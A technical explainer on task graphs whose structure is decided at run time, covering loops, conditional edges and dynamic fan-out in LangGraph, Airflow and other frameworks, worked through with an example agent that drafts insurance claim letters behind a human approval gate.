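# Task graphs whose shape is decided during the run: loops, conditional branches and dynamic fan-out

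## Task graphs and the parts a run can decide

A task graph describes a job as a set of nodes with arrows between them. Each node is one unit of work, such as running a program, querying a database, calling a language model or asking a person for approval. The arrows, or directed edges, show what may or must come next. An edge from A to B can mean that B waits for A to finish, that B uses what A produced, or both. Engineers have long used such graphs to schedule work across machines. Software developers now also use them to lay out the steps an AI agent can take. An AI agent is a program in which a language model does some of the work and often chooses the next step.

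The most common kind of task graph is the directed acyclic graph, or DAG, in which no path along the arrows returns to a node it has left. A graph has this property exactly when its nodes can be listed in an order where every arrow points forward. A computer can find such an order, or establish that none exists, in time proportional to the size of the graph. Running the job is then mostly a matter of starting each node once the nodes it depends on have finished. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, attributes the appeal of DAGs to explicit dependencies and tractable scheduling, and warns against treating "workflow" and "DAG" as synonyms.

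The same property lets a reviewer list the tasks in a fixed DAG with no branches, see what each one waits for and count them before the run starts, because every node is a task that will run. Retries complicate the count only slightly. According to Apache Airflow's *Dags*, a manual page for a widely used open-source scheduler, the graph's definition also sets how many times to retry a task, so a task with two retries makes at most three attempts.

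Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and other infrastructure from a written configuration, takes this idea nearly to its limit. Its maker, HashiCorp, describes a plan command that compares the configuration with what already exists and proposes changes without making them, so that a team can review them first. A user can save the plan, and HashiCorp says Terraform will then perform only the changes in it. A configuration can ask for one copy of a resource per item in a collection, but according to HashiCorp's *for_each reference*, Terraform must be able to determine every item before it acts on any remote system. A set of four user names works and produces four accounts, while a set that depends on an ID that a remote service will generate later causes an error. The reviewer can therefore see how many copies there will be, but not every value, since such an ID is unknown until the service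 creates it.

Few agents could work under such a rule, because what they find along the way decides what they do next.

### A letter about an insurance claim

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to write to a customer about a claim. The agent lists the files in the claim and reads each one. It drafts a letter, then checks the draft. If the check fails, it goes back to drafting. If the check passes, the job waits until a person approves the letter, and then the agent sends it.

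Six nodes are enough to draw this job, but the graph is no longer a fixed DAG. Reading is a *dynamic fan-out*, a node that runs once per item of a list whose length is unknown until the run produces it. The check leads to a *conditional edge*, where a function looks at the job's current state during the run and chooses the next node. It can choose the drafting node, which creates a *cycle*, a path that returns to an earlier node. Each pass through drafting and checking is a *round*. The wait for approval is a *human gate*. The agent library LangGraph has primitives for all of these, and Airflow can also turn one task into many once a list exists.

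| Node | What the written graph shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List files | Runs first, once | How many files there are |
| Read file | Runs once per file, after the listing | The number of readings, and what the files contain |
| Draft letter | Starts after all the readings, or after a failed check | The number of drafts, and their text |
| Check letter | Follows every draft, with two ways out | Which way out, each time |
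| Human gate | Stands between a passed check and sending | Whether the person approves, and how closely they look |
| Send | Runs last, after approval | The letter and its recipient |

A node run is one execution of a node. A claim with three files and a first draft that fails its check takes ten node runs: one listing, three readings, two drafts, two checks, one approval and one sending. With forty files and four failed checks, the same six nodes take 53. In general, *n* files and *r* rounds of drafting and checking take *n* + 2*r* + 3 node runs, and the drawing shows neither *n* nor *r*. A reviewer could ask for a *cap*, a limit that the runtime enforces on rounds, tasks, time or money, so that *r*, at least, would have a maximum.

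### Template, realized graph and trace

The graph on the page, the graph that one run used and the record of that run need separate names. Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey of workflows for language-model agents, supply them. A *template* is a reusable specification with five parts:

Ḡ = (V, E, Φ, Σ, A)

V is the set of nodes and E is the set of directed edges. Φ holds each node's settings, such as its prompt, tools and choice of model. Σ is the policy that schedules nodes and routes between them, and A is the set of activations or edits that a run may make. In the claim letter, V has six members, Φ includes the drafting prompt, Σ includes the function that acts on the check's verdict, and A allows one reading per file and nothing else. A diagram of boxes and arrows usually shows a reviewer little more than V and E. The other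 three parts are in code and configuration, and so is much of what a run can decide.

The *realized graph* is the structure that a particular run actually uses. It may match the template, or it may result from selecting part of the template, instantiating optional nodes or applying permitted edits. The *trace* is what executing that graph leaves behind, a sequence

τ = {(s_t, a_t, o_t, c_t)}, for t = 1, …, T

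in which each entry holds the state of the system, the action it took, the observation that came back and the cost in tokens, tool calls, time or money. For the three-file claim, the realized graph has eight nodes, three of them readings. The trace has at least ten entries, plus one for any reading that timed out and needed a second try.

Repetition makes the boundary between the realized graph and the trace slightly unclear. Yue and colleagues illustrate their terms with a pipeline of planner, retriever, executor and verifier, and assign its retries to the trace. By that reading, a second draft adds an entry to the trace and doesn't change the realized graph. Three readings of three files could belong to either. The tidier convention is to put tasks that the run creates in the realized graph and repeats of an existing node in the trace.

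Versions of this distinction are older than agents. *Workflow Patterns* (van der Aalst, ter Hofstede and colleagues, 2003), a catalogue of control structures in business software, separates a process definition from a case, which is one instance of it, such as an insurance claim. Scientific computing has "prospective provenance", which *Towards dimensions and granularity in a unified workflow and data provenance framework* (2025) likens to a recipe for future executions, and "retrospective provenance", the record of past ones. Both vocabularies distinguish only a plan and a record. The realized graph needs its own name when runs differ in structure as well as in data. For example, a claim with 3 files and a claim with 40 share a template, but their realized graphs have 8 and 45 nodes.

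### When the structure settles and how far it can vary

Yue and colleagues place workflows on two scales. *Graph determination time* is the point at which a run's structure becomes final. It is offline if developers settle the structure before deployment, pre-execution if the system produces a graph for this run once, before starting it, and in-execution if the system revises the graph as it goes. *Graph plasticity mode* is how the structure may vary in use:

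- *none*: the structure does not vary
- *select*: the system activates or prunes parts of a larger fixed graph
- *generate*: it constructs a graph for this run before execution
- *edit*: it adds, removes, rewires or rewrites structure during execution

A branch or loop that an author wrote into the template counts as offline and none. The survey's example is a rule to retry a failed retrieval once, which "remains static because the branching logic is fixed in the template". The claim letter's cycle is also static in this sense, even though nobody knows before the run which way the conditional edge will go, or how often. *A Terminology for Scientific Workflow Systems* (2025) instead treats conditional branches as part of what makes a workflow dynamic, so the two papers give the same branch opposite labels. Yue and colleagues base the label on when someone wrote the alternatives down, while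 the terminology paper bases it on the run's ability to react to conditions.

The survey's use of "static" makes sense for review, because developers can check a reusable template before deployment. Yue and colleagues count this among the attractions of static designs. But a static design can still be unpredictable or hard to verify. They list workflows with loops and rich conditionals among their open problems and call them hard to validate statically.

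The fan-out is harder to place on the scales. The claim letter's author fixed the kind of task and the rule for copying it, which suggests rating it "offline" and "none", as with a loop. But the copies are created during the run, and Yue and colleagues count spawning a new agent after seeing execution feedback as a dynamic change. It is probably best to rate the two parts separately, with the kind of task settled offline and the number of copies settled only in execution.

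If a model writes a new graph for each claim, the system is classified as pre-execution and generate, even if developers finished training the model long before. If the model can also add a step after reading the files, such as a call to a witness, the classification changes to in-execution and edit. Under generation, the only reusable part may be a vocabulary of permitted operations, so a reviewer can read only that vocabulary until the model writes the graph for a particular claim. A person can still read the graph before it runs, but they have to do so for every claim.

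Selection looks like the mildest of the modes that let a run decide the graph's shape. Yue and colleagues point out that a pruned graph inherits its validity from the larger one but cannot include a step the larger one lacks, which they see partly as a limitation. A reviewer may well like this restriction, since no unfamiliar node can appear. But a policy that drops nodes to save money could drop the check or the human gate unless something protects them. Yue and colleagues find that the burden of validation, stopping and budget control grows from selection through generation to editing, and they offer their broad conclusions as patterns across papers rather than laws.

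Neither scale records what makes the decisions. Alnasir proposes a continuum that does, at least for learned models. At one end, a model computes a result at a fixed stage. Further along, its output selects among bounded alternatives, and further still it repeatedly creates, cancels or reprioritises tasks. At the far end, the run's results also update the model. Drafting the letter belongs at the fixed-stage end. If a model also performs the check, its verdict selects among bounded alternatives. Replacing that model with a test that only looks for a missing claim number would leave the graph and its place on both of the survey's scales unchanged, but the check's outcome would be much easier to predict.

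### Four questions about a run

A review before the run can limit which steps occur, in what order, how many times, and with what inputs and effects. These are four separate questions, and the limits can easily be tight for one and loose for another.

In the claim letter, the template shows every step that can run, provided that the run cannot edit the graph. It also shows much about their order. Every route to sending passes through the gate, and every route to the gate passes through a check, whichever way the conditional edge goes in a given round.

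Van der Aalst and colleagues sorted repeated tasks by when the number of copies becomes known. The designer may know it beforehand, as when a request for hazardous material needs three authorizations. It may become known during the run but before any copy starts, as with the flights in a trip. Or it may never be known in advance, as with eyewitness reports in an insurance claim, where new witnesses may surface while staff are still processing the earlier ones. The files in the claim letter resemble the flights, because the count is final once the listing finishes, and a runtime could stop there and show the count to someone. If one file could lead the agent to another, the files would resemble the eyewitness reports, as the rounds of drafting already do.

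The graph shows least about the tasks' inputs and effects. In Apache Airflow's own description, the graph "doesn't care about what is happening inside the tasks". A node labelled "send" could post an apology to the claimant or the whole medical file to a stranger, and the graph would look the same. The human gate helps because the person sees the actual letter, but only during the run.

A system's documentation describes what its runtime allows a run to decide, but not how people use the system. Airflow, for instance, requires a branching function to name tasks directly downstream of it, so a branch can choose only among tasks already in the graph. Static analysis examines a graph or program without running it, so it can cover every run at once. It works best for questions about steps and their order. It often uses an over-approximation, a description that includes everything a run could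 do and possibly things no run will do. When a sound check passes, the property holds for every run the model covers, but the model often leaves out a tool's effect on the outside world.

Faults collected from real projects show what people write, including loops with nothing to stop them, but they can't show how common such faults are unless someone has also counted the projects without them. A controlled experiment can show whether letting the plan change during the run affects success or cost, but only for the tasks and models tested.

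After a run, traces provide the counts and many of the inputs and effects. But as Alnasir notes, a record that task B followed task A does not explain why B ran instead of C. To explain that, the record also needs the model's version, its input and the rule or threshold that turned its output into a branch.

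## Loops, conditional edges and fan-out in LangGraph

LangGraph is an open-source library for building agents as graphs of ordinary functions. LangChain, the company that makes it, documents when each node runs and how data moves between nodes in enough detail to follow the claim letter through a whole run. The library changes quickly. Version 1.2.24 came out on 20 November 2026, according to CERN's Python package index (*langgraph 1.2.24*, 2026). The default limit on the length of a run has changed twice since version 1.0.5.

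### How a run proceeds

Every LangGraph program keeps a shared *state*, a set of named slots that nodes read and write. A node returns only the slots it changes. Each slot has a *reducer*, a function that combines the old value with the node's update:

new value = reducer(old value, update)

The default reducer replaces the old value with the update. A developer can choose a different reducer for any slot, often one that appends. If a slot holds the list ["hi"] and a node returns ["bye"], the default leaves ["bye"], while an appending reducer leaves ["hi", "bye"].

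The run advances in *super-steps*, an idea from Pregel, Google's system for computing over very large graphs. Nodes send messages along edges, and a node becomes active when a message reaches it. In each super-step, all active nodes run in parallel, LangGraph merges their updates through the reducers, and their messages activate the nodes for the next super-step. The run ends when no node is active and no message is in transit.

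Nodes in the same super-step don't receive each other's updates. In an example from LangChain's how-to guide *use graph api*, node A adds its name to a list, and then nodes B and C run together and add theirs. B and C each receive a list with only A on it, and node D, which runs one super-step later, receives all three names.

An edge in LangGraph therefore triggers the next node without making it wait for other nodes. The edge from reading to drafting means that a finished reading sets off a draft. In the claim letter, drafting does wait for every reading, but only because all the readings share a super-step. If some files first needed a translation node, the other files would be read one super-step sooner and would set off a draft without the translated ones. The translated files would then set off a second draft. A reviewer who knows DAG schedulers could easily miss this problem because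 the graph looks correct. LangChain provides a `defer` setting to fix it, which holds a node back until all other pending tasks have finished.

### The claim letter in code

The code below builds the claim letter's six nodes. It leaves out the imports and the helper functions, such as `find_files` and `post`.

```python
class Claim(TypedDict):
    claim_id: str
    files: list[str]
    notes: Annotated[list[str], operator.add]   # appends
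    letter: str                                 # overwrites
    verdict: str
    decision: str

def list_files(state):  return {"files": find_files(state["claim_id"])}
def read_file(item):    return {"notes": [summarise(item["file"])]}
def write_draft(state): return {"letter": compose(state["notes"])}
def check_draft(state): return {"verdict": judge(state["letter"])}
def send_letter(state): post(state["letter"])

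def approve(state) -> Command[Literal["send_letter", END]]:
    answer = interrupt(state["letter"])         # wait for a person
    return Command(update={"decision": answer},
                   goto="send_letter" if answer == "yes" else END)

def one_per_file(state):
    return [Send("read_file", {"file": f}) for f in state["files"]]

def by_verdict(state):
    return state["verdict"]                     # "pass" or "fail"

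g = StateGraph(Claim)
for node in [list_files, read_file, write_draft,
             check_draft, approve, send_letter]:
    g.add_node(node)

g.add_edge(START, "list_files")
g.add_conditional_edges("list_files", one_per_file, ["read_file"])
g.add_edge("read_file", "write_draft")
g.add_edge("write_draft", "check_draft")
g.add_conditional_edges("check_draft", by_verdict,
                        {"fail": "write_draft", "pass": "approve"})
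graph = g.compile(checkpointer=saver)           # saver stores paused runs
```

A claim with three files, whose first draft fails its check, goes like this:

| Super-step | What runs | What changes in the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_files` | `files` receives three names |
| 2 | `read_file`, three times in parallel | `notes` grows by three entries |
| 3 | `write_draft` | `letter` holds the first draft |
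| 4 | `check_draft` | `verdict` becomes "fail" |
| 5 | `write_draft` | The second draft replaces the first |
| 6 | `check_draft` | `verdict` becomes "pass" |
| 7 | `approve` | The run pauses, then `decision` becomes "yes" |
| 8 | `send_letter` | Nothing, but the letter goes out |

The ten node runs take eight super-steps, because the three readings share one. Nothing follows `send_letter`, so no message remains and the run stops.

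The `notes` slot needs a reducer because three readings write to it at the same time, and LangGraph needs a rule for merging them. Without one, the run fails with an error about concurrent updates, according to a reply to rkauf's *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)*, a thread on LangChain's forum. A claim with a single file involves no concurrent writes, so testing only one-file claims would not reveal a missing reducer. Even with the reducer, LangChain warns that updates from parallel nodes may arrive in an inconsistent order, so two runs on identical files could give the drafting model its notes in different orders.

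LangGraph saves its progress only between super-steps, so when the person answers after the pause in super-step 7, `approve` starts again from its first line. This time `interrupt` returns the answer instead of pausing. Any code above `interrupt` therefore runs twice, so a line added there to e-mail the supervisor would send two e-mails.

A resumed run also uses the graph as it exists when the run resumes, and LangChain explicitly allows developers to add nodes and change edges while a run is paused. The main restriction is that they must not rename or remove a node that the run is about to enter. A claim that waits a week for approval may therefore continue through a template written after the reviewer saw the claim. To prevent this, a team could record the template's version with each paused run and refuse to resume under a different one.

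### Conditional edges and their declared targets

After `check_draft` finishes, LangGraph calls `by_verdict` with the current state, and the value it returns determines what runs next. A routing function can return one node's name, several names to run in parallel, or the marker that ends the run. The function is ordinary code and can call a language model, so a model can make a decision on an arrow, where a reader who looks only at the boxes would not expect one.

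The dictionary in the last `add_conditional_edges` line maps "fail" to `write_draft` and "pass" to `approve`, and the drawing of the graph shows those two arrows. Without this map, the function must return node names directly, and a type hint on the function, such as `-> Literal["write_draft", "approve"]`, can declare the targets instead. If there is neither a map nor a type hint, the drawing shows every node in the graph as a possible target, according to LangChain's reference page *add_conditional_edges*.

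For the claim letter, that would mean an arrow from the check straight to sending. The picture would add several routes that the function never takes, so a reviewer could not use it to confirm that a person sees every letter. They would have to read `by_verdict` instead, which is easy for one line of code and much harder if the function gets the name of the next node from a model.

A dictionary also seems to limit what happens during the run. If the checking model answers "looks fine" instead of "pass", the dictionary has no matching entry, which raises an error according to a Machine Learning Plus tutorial. This is inconvenient for whoever operates the agent, but a reviewer should welcome it because the run stops instead of going somewhere unexpected. LangChain mentions only a type hint's effect on the drawing, so the dictionary is safer where the route matters.

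### Send

An ordinary edge runs the next node once, with the shared state as input. `Send` lets a routing function run the same node many times, each time with its own input. In the code above, `one_per_file` returns a list of `Send` objects, one per file. Each contains the name of a node and the input for one run. LangGraph then carries out all of these runs in the next super-step.

The drawing shows a single arrow from `list_files` to `read_file`, whether the claim has 3 files or 3,000. The node's name is a fixed string in the code, so a reviewer can see which function will run. The number of tasks and their inputs come from the data, and the routing function can assemble those inputs in any way. Because the name is an ordinary argument, a function could instead take it from the state or from a model's answer, and then the kind of task would also be decided during the run.

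LangGraph has no hard-coded limit on the number of parallel runs, according to the reply to rkauf, whose own workflow could have 70 in a single thread. The `max_concurrency` setting limits how many run at once, and the rest wait. This protects a database from overload but doesn't reduce the total number of runs, so the bill for 3,000 readings is the same at any speed. A developer who wants a maximum total has to add one in code, for instance by raising an error in `one_per_file` when the list has more than 100 entries.

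If a claim has no files, `one_per_file` returns an empty list and sends no message. By the stopping rule, the run should then end after one super-step, with no letter. The count of *n* + 2*r* + 3 node runs holds only for claims with at least one file. An insurer would probably prefer an explicit branch for the empty case, because a run that ends for lack of messages looks much like one that has finished its work.

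### Command

`Command` lets a node update the state and choose the next node in one return value. The `approve` function uses it to record the person's answer and then go either to `send_letter` or to the end. The routing is in the function's body, so no `add_edge` line leads out of `approve`. Outside the body, the routing appears only in the function's return annotation, `Command[Literal["send_letter", END]]`.

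LangChain says the annotation "tells LangGraph which edges to render" and doesn't describe any check of it when the node runs. An example in its how-to guide shows that routing works without the annotation. A node inside a nested graph picks one of two nodes in the enclosing graph and jumps to it. The node's function has no annotation and no edge leads to either target, but the graph still compiles and the run reaches the chosen node.

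That example doesn't show what happens when the function returns a node that its annotation doesn't list. A team that relies on annotations can find out for its version of LangGraph with a short test. Until someone runs it, it's best to treat the annotation as a statement of the author's intent.

An undeclared conditional edge gives the drawing too many arrows, while an unannotated `Command` gives it too few. Missing arrows are much worse for review because they don't look like a warning, and the node may even look like a proper ending. A tutorial on LangGraph 1.2 at krishnaik.in shows that the drawing adds an arrow to the end from any node with no successor, so an unannotated `approve` would probably appear as the last step of the job, with `send_letter` unconnected beside it.

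A tool, which is a function that a model can call, can also return a `Command` that chooses the next node. If the drafting node had a customer lookup tool, a route to `send_letter` could be in the file that defines that tool, and whether the tool is called would depend on the model's output.

In the code above, every route to sending still passes through the human gate, but a reviewer can't confirm this from the drawing alone. They also have to search every node and tool for `Command` and read what each one can return. The list of nodes is more reliable, because `Send` and `Command` can only choose among nodes that the author has added.

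An edge written with `add_edge` still fires when the same node returns a `Command`. If a developer connects `approve` to `send_letter` with an ordinary edge, later adds the `Command`, and forgets to delete the old edge, the letter goes out even when the person answers "no". The `Command` routes to the end, but the old edge also activates `send_letter`. A reviewer would be unlikely to notice the mistake in a drawing of the graph, because a correct drawing also has an arrow from approval to sending. LangChain warns against mixing ordinary edges with `Command` routing.

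LangChain's *Build checklist for the Graph API* advises developers to keep routing in edges and use `Command` only for a few listed purposes. It also suggests drawing the graph to review its structure. The advice is sensible, and developers who follow it will get fairly accurate drawings, though the documentation can't show how many do.

### What compilation lets through

A developer must compile a LangGraph graph before running it. LangChain says this step runs "a few basic checks" on the graph's structure, such as checking for orphaned nodes. The orphan check can't be very strict, since the nested-graph example compiles with two nodes that no declared edge reaches. This leniency is reasonable because a `Command` might route to those nodes without any declaration that the compiler could check.

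LangGraph also compiles graphs that contain a loop with no exit. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, a help page for the error such a loop causes, gives an example with two nodes, a and b, and an edge from each to the other. This graph fails only when its run reaches the recursion limit.

LangGraph's drawing of the graph has had bugs. NewReleases' *pypi langgraph 0.4.1* lists a fix for a conditional edge that was missing from the exported graph, and its *pypi langgraph 0.4.4* lists a fix for drawing nodes that loop back to themselves. Both versions are old, but branches and loops are what a reviewer most needs the drawing to show, so it makes sense to compare it with the code, at least for the most important routes.

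### The recursion limit

A loop in LangGraph normally ends when a routing function directs execution out of the loop. As a fallback, the *recursion limit* caps the number of super-steps in one run. LangGraph raises an error if the run reaches this limit with work still to do.

LangChain's how-to guide has a small example with a limit of four super-steps. Node A runs, then B, then C and D together, then A again, which makes five node runs in four super-steps. The error then appears.

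The difference between the number of calls and the number of super-steps grows quickly when an agent works in parallel. In a question on LangChain's forum, *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a user reported a successful run with the limit at 50, in which the agent made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls. That total of 77 rules out a cap of 50 calls, but it fits a cap on super-steps if the model often requested several tools at once. The model calls would then take 17 super-steps and the batches of tools about as many, for a total of roughly 34.

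The recursion limit therefore restricts the number of super-steps in a run, but not the number of parallel tasks in each one. A claim with 3 files and a claim with 3,000 use the same number of super-steps if they need the same number of drafts.

LangGraph's default recursion limit was 25 for a long time, set by a line of source code quoted in the reply to rkauf. Version 1.0.6 raised it to 10,000, and it has been 10,007 since version 1.1.4. For the claim letter, the first change raised the maximum from about ten drafts to about five thousand.

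The default recursion limit in 1.1.4 is 10,007, probably because users are unlikely to choose that number themselves. The release notes in NewReleases' *pypi langgraph 1.1.4* list a fix to "avoid recursion limit default sentinel collision". A sentinel is a value that a program treats as a signal, here presumably that the user has not set a limit. If the sentinel were 10,000, the program couldn't distinguish a user who chose 10,000 from one who set no limit.

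LangChain's documentation records the jump from 25 to 10,000 without giving a reason, but complaints are a plausible one. LangChain acknowledges on its help page that complex graphs can reach the default limit without any fault, and users on its forum have asked how to raise it. The limit of 25 super-steps stopped some good runs, but it also stopped runaway loops early. At 10,007, the limit rarely interrupts a good run, but an endless loop of model calls could become very expensive before reaching it. The new default is best seen as protection against a run that never ends, because it is far too high to control a budget.

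The recursion limit in effect may also differ from the one a reviewer finds. Since LangGraph 0.3.10 (NewReleases, *github langchain-ai/langgraph 0.3.10*), an environment variable on the machine that runs the graph can change the default. The caller can also set a different limit for each run. The reference page for *recursion_limit* in LangChain, the base library beneath LangGraph, still lists the default as 25.

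rkauf reported this problem in another forum thread, *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*. Setting the limit to 100 in code worked on a local machine, but the same program stopped at 25 on LangChain's hosting service, and the environment variable made no difference there either. This is a single report, but with today's default, the same kind of fault would leave the cap a hundred times higher than intended.

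An author can avoid most of this by putting a cap in the graph. In LangChain's basic example of a loop, the routing function ends the run once a list in the state has seven entries. The claim letter's graph could count drafts in the same way, and after the fifth failure `by_verdict` could send the claim to a colleague instead of letting the run end in an error. The cap would also be in the code that the reviewer reads.

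LangChain also provides caps on model calls and tool calls for agents built with its higher-level library. According to a reply in another forum thread, Jewells's *Loop prevention in Deep Agents with repeated tool calls*, the tool cap can apply to one tool or all of them, and to a single run or a whole conversation. By default, the model receives an error message when it reaches the cap and can carry on without the tool. The number of calls is closer to what an operator pays for than the count used by the recursion limit and, unlike that count, grows with the width of a run. Jewells had written a custom loop detector and found that it also stopped agents with legitimate reasons to repeat a call. A fixed cap works without any judgment of whether a repetition is useful, though it can still cut off useful work.

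### Caps in other frameworks

Other agent frameworks allow cycles and cap them in different units. Strands Agents' *Graph Multi-Agent Pattern* describes two optional caps in the framework's Python version, one on the total number of node executions and one on running time. It gives no default for either, but its example, in which a writer and a reviewer pass a draft back and forth, allows ten executions and five minutes. Orkes, a much smaller framework, limits how many times a run can follow each edge, with a default of 25.

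| Framework | What the cap counts | Default | Claim with 3 files, 2 drafts | Claim with 40 files, 2 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Super-steps | 10,007 | 8 | 8 |
| Strands Agents (Python) | Node executions | None given | 10 | 47 |
| Orkes | Passes along each edge | 25 | 2, from drafting to checking | 2, from drafting to checking |

The last two columns show what each unit would count for the same job. Of the three units, only node executions increase with the number of files, so only a limit on node executions would catch an unexpectedly large fan-out. Orkes's unit is the easiest to reason about for a single loop, because a limit of 25 on the edge from drafting to checking means at most 25 checks. A reviewer who sees "limit: 25" in a configuration file needs to know the unit to understand what the limit restricts.

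The Python and TypeScript versions of Strands can run the same graph differently. In Python, a node with several incoming edges runs as soon as any one of them is satisfied, much as in LangGraph, whereas in TypeScript it waits for all of them. When a run exceeds its cap, the Python version returns a result marked as failed, while the TypeScript version throws an exception. A Python program that ignores the returned status could therefore carry on after a capped run, whereas an uncaught exception would halt a TypeScript program.

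Strands also offers a tool that lets an agent build the nodes and edges itself during the run. The tool accepts only acyclic graphs, so the agent cannot use it to create loops, although an application's own graph can contain them, with whatever caps its author has set.

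## Tasks created during the run in Airflow and other schedulers

Airflow doesn't allow cycles either, so no task in an Airflow DAG can lead back to an earlier one. But with *dynamic task mapping*, Airflow can set the number of copies of a task during the run. This is much like LangGraph's `Send`, with the useful restriction that the developer specifies in the file which task to map, so the task's name can't come from the data.

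### Reading the file and running the tasks

An Airflow DAG is a Python file, and Airflow reads it by executing it. The code that describes the graph runs at that point, while the code inside the tasks waits for a run. A developer who knows that every claim has the same three files can write an ordinary loop:

```python
for path in ["claim.pdf", "photo.jpg", "invoice.pdf"]:
    read_file(path)
```

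By the time anyone opens the graph, the loop has finished and left three separate tasks. A reviewer can count them.

The same loop could fetch its list from a database. Airflow rereads DAG files repeatedly, so the graph might have 3 reading tasks in the morning and 40 in the afternoon, even though nobody has changed the code. A reviewer who approved the graph in the morning would not have seen the afternoon's version.

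Dynamic task mapping postpones the count until the run. According to Apache Airflow's *Dynamic Task Mapping*, the scheduler creates the copies right before the mapped task runs, one for each input. The first three steps of the claim letter would look like this:

```python
@task
def list_files(claim_id):
    return find_files(claim_id)            # a list of paths

@task
def read_file(path, language):
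    return summarise(path, language)

@task
def write_draft(notes):
    return compose(notes)

files = list_files("C-1042")
notes = read_file.partial(language="en").expand(path=files)
write_draft(notes)
```

The `expand` call specifies the argument that varies between copies, and `partial` sets the ones that stay the same. If the claim has three files, `list_files` runs as a normal task and returns three paths. The scheduler then creates three *task instances* of `read_file`, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and gives each one a path and the language "en". After all three finish, `write_draft` runs once and receives their notes as a sequence.

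By default, an Airflow task waits for every task directly upstream of it. The drafting task therefore doesn't start while some files are still going through an extra translation step, as it can when a LangGraph edge triggers it.

Before the run, the drawing has a single box for `read_file`. Once the scheduler has created the copies, their number appears in brackets beside the task's name. *Create dynamic Airflow tasks*, a guide from Astronomer, which sells hosted Airflow, shows a run whose realized graph has 49 copies of the second task.

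Airflow catches some mistakes as it reads the file. For example, it rejects a DAG if a task that maps over another task's output is set to start immediately, regardless of upstream tasks, because the list wouldn't exist yet. Other mistakes appear only during the run. If `list_files` returns a single string instead of a list, Airflow doesn't detect the mistake until it tries to map over the string.

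### A reviewed shape with an unreviewed action

Much about a mapped task is already settled when someone reviews the file that defines it. The file contains the task's code and its place in the execution order. Some settings, including the task's name and the queue that determines which workers run it, must be the same for every copy.

How much this guarantees depends on which argument varies. Apache Airflow illustrates its limit on parallel copies with an example much like this one:

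```python
BashOperator.partial(max_active_tis_per_dag=16, task_id="run_all"
                     ).expand(bash_command=commands)
```

`BashOperator` runs a shell command, and here the command is the mapped argument. If `commands` comes from an earlier task, a reviewer knows where `run_all` sits in the graph and that at most 16 copies will run at once, but not what the copies will do. One command could count the lines in a file and the next could delete the directory. If a language model produced the list, it would be writing the program during the run, after the graph's shape had passed review.

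A safer version fixes the command and lets only the file vary:

```python
def as_env(path):
    return {"FILE": path}

BashOperator.partial(task_id="count_lines",
                     bash_command='wc -l -- "$FILE"'
                     ).expand(env=files.map(as_env))
```

Every copy now counts lines, and the list determines only which file each copy opens. The small function also matters, because an upstream task that supplied the whole set of environment variables could change settings that affect how the command runs. Airflow normally fills in placeholders such as the run's date, but it doesn't do this in mapped values, so a strangely named file can't exploit that mechanism. The list could still include a file that the task shouldn't read, and the worker's permissions have to prevent that.

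The drawing shows both versions as one box with a number beside it. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to find each `expand` call and work out what the worst value of the mapped argument could do.

### Mapping over several lists

If a developer passes more than one list to `expand`, Airflow creates a copy of the task for every combination of their items. Mapping an addition over x = [2, 4, 8] and y = [5, 10] produces six copies. In an example from Astronomer, lists of two, four and five items produce 40. Astronomer suggests using this *cross product* to tune machine-learning models, where the developer wants to try every combination.

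Airflow's `expand` creates a copy of the task for every combination of items in its lists, which does real damage when the items are meant to be paired. Suppose an insurer has three finished letters and three addresses, and a developer writes `send.expand(letter=letters, address=addresses)`. Airflow creates nine copies, and every claimant receives all three letters. The call looks natural, and the drawing of the graph looks the same as it would for three copies.

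`expand_kwargs` is the right tool for pairs. It takes a list of dictionaries and creates one copy of the task per dictionary. Each dictionary holds a full set of varying arguments, so a letter and its address stay together. The drawback is that the dictionary's keys name the arguments to set, so when an upstream task produces the dictionaries, its output determines which arguments vary as well as their values.

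Airflow can also `zip` two lists, pairing their items by position. By default it stops at the end of the shorter list and drops whatever remains in the longer one. If the first of three addresses is missing from its list, the first letter goes to the second claimant, the second letter goes to the third, and nobody gets the third letter, but no task fails.

### Empty lists, filters and branches

If the list is empty, Airflow creates no copies and marks the mapped task as skipped. By default it also skips the tasks downstream, according to Astronomer, so a claim with no files gets no letter. It would probably get no letter in LangGraph either, but Airflow at least records the tasks as skipped, which distinguishes them from finished ones.

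A developer can change this with a trigger rule, which sets the conditions that earlier tasks must meet before a task can run. Apache Airflow has an example in which a job finds no damaged records but still runs a final task to report that there was nothing to repair. The same rule would be a bad idea for `write_draft`, because the model would write to the claimant without any notes.

A list can also get shorter during the run, depending on the data. A mapped task can drop an item by returning nothing for it, or a function passed to `map`, like `as_env` above, can raise an exception that skips the item. That function runs as a preliminary step of the downstream task, so it doesn't appear in the drawing. A filter that removed every medical file would therefore be easy to miss, though it might matter more to the claimant than any task shown.

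Airflow can also map over a group of tasks. Each item gets its own copy of the group, so one file can be summarized while another is still being converted. The group can contain a branch that depends on its input. In Apache Airflow's example, a group has three alternative tasks, and the inputs "a", "b" and "c" each lead to a different one. An insurer could use this to send photographs to an image model and documents to a text model. Both alternatives would be in the template, so the reviewer would see every kind of task that could run, but not how many files would go to each model.

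Developers can't write the branch as an ordinary `if` in the group's function. Airflow runs that function while parsing the DAG file, when the input is only a placeholder for a value that doesn't exist yet. The `if` tests the placeholder, so all copies of the group get the same structure. Someone reading the code could easily mistake the `if` for a decision about each input file.

Airflow also forbids mapping inside a mapped group. If the claim's files are e-mails with attachments, the group that handles an e-mail can't create one task per attachment. The ban keeps the run's structure fairly flat, but it isn't a safety measure. Apache Airflow says the feature wouldn't be especially hard to build but would complicate the user interface, and that user feedback might change the decision. The ban is simple to get round, because a later task can gather all the attachments into one list for a second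 map to work through.

### What the limits count

Airflow limits both how many copies of a task a map can create and how many can run at once. `max_map_length` sets the first limit, which is 1,024 by default. `max_active_tis_per_dag` limits how many copies of a task run at once across all active runs of the DAG, and `max_active_tis_per_dagrun` limits how many do so within one run. Like `max_concurrency` in LangGraph, these last two settings slow a large job down without reducing the number of copies it has to run.

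According to Apache Airflow's documentation, `max_map_length` is the maximum number of tasks that `expand` can create, and a source task fails if it returns a list longer than that. The two limits are equivalent for a map over one list, but not for a cross product, which creates a task for every combination of items. The code enforces the limit on list length, so a cross product can create more tasks than `max_map_length`.

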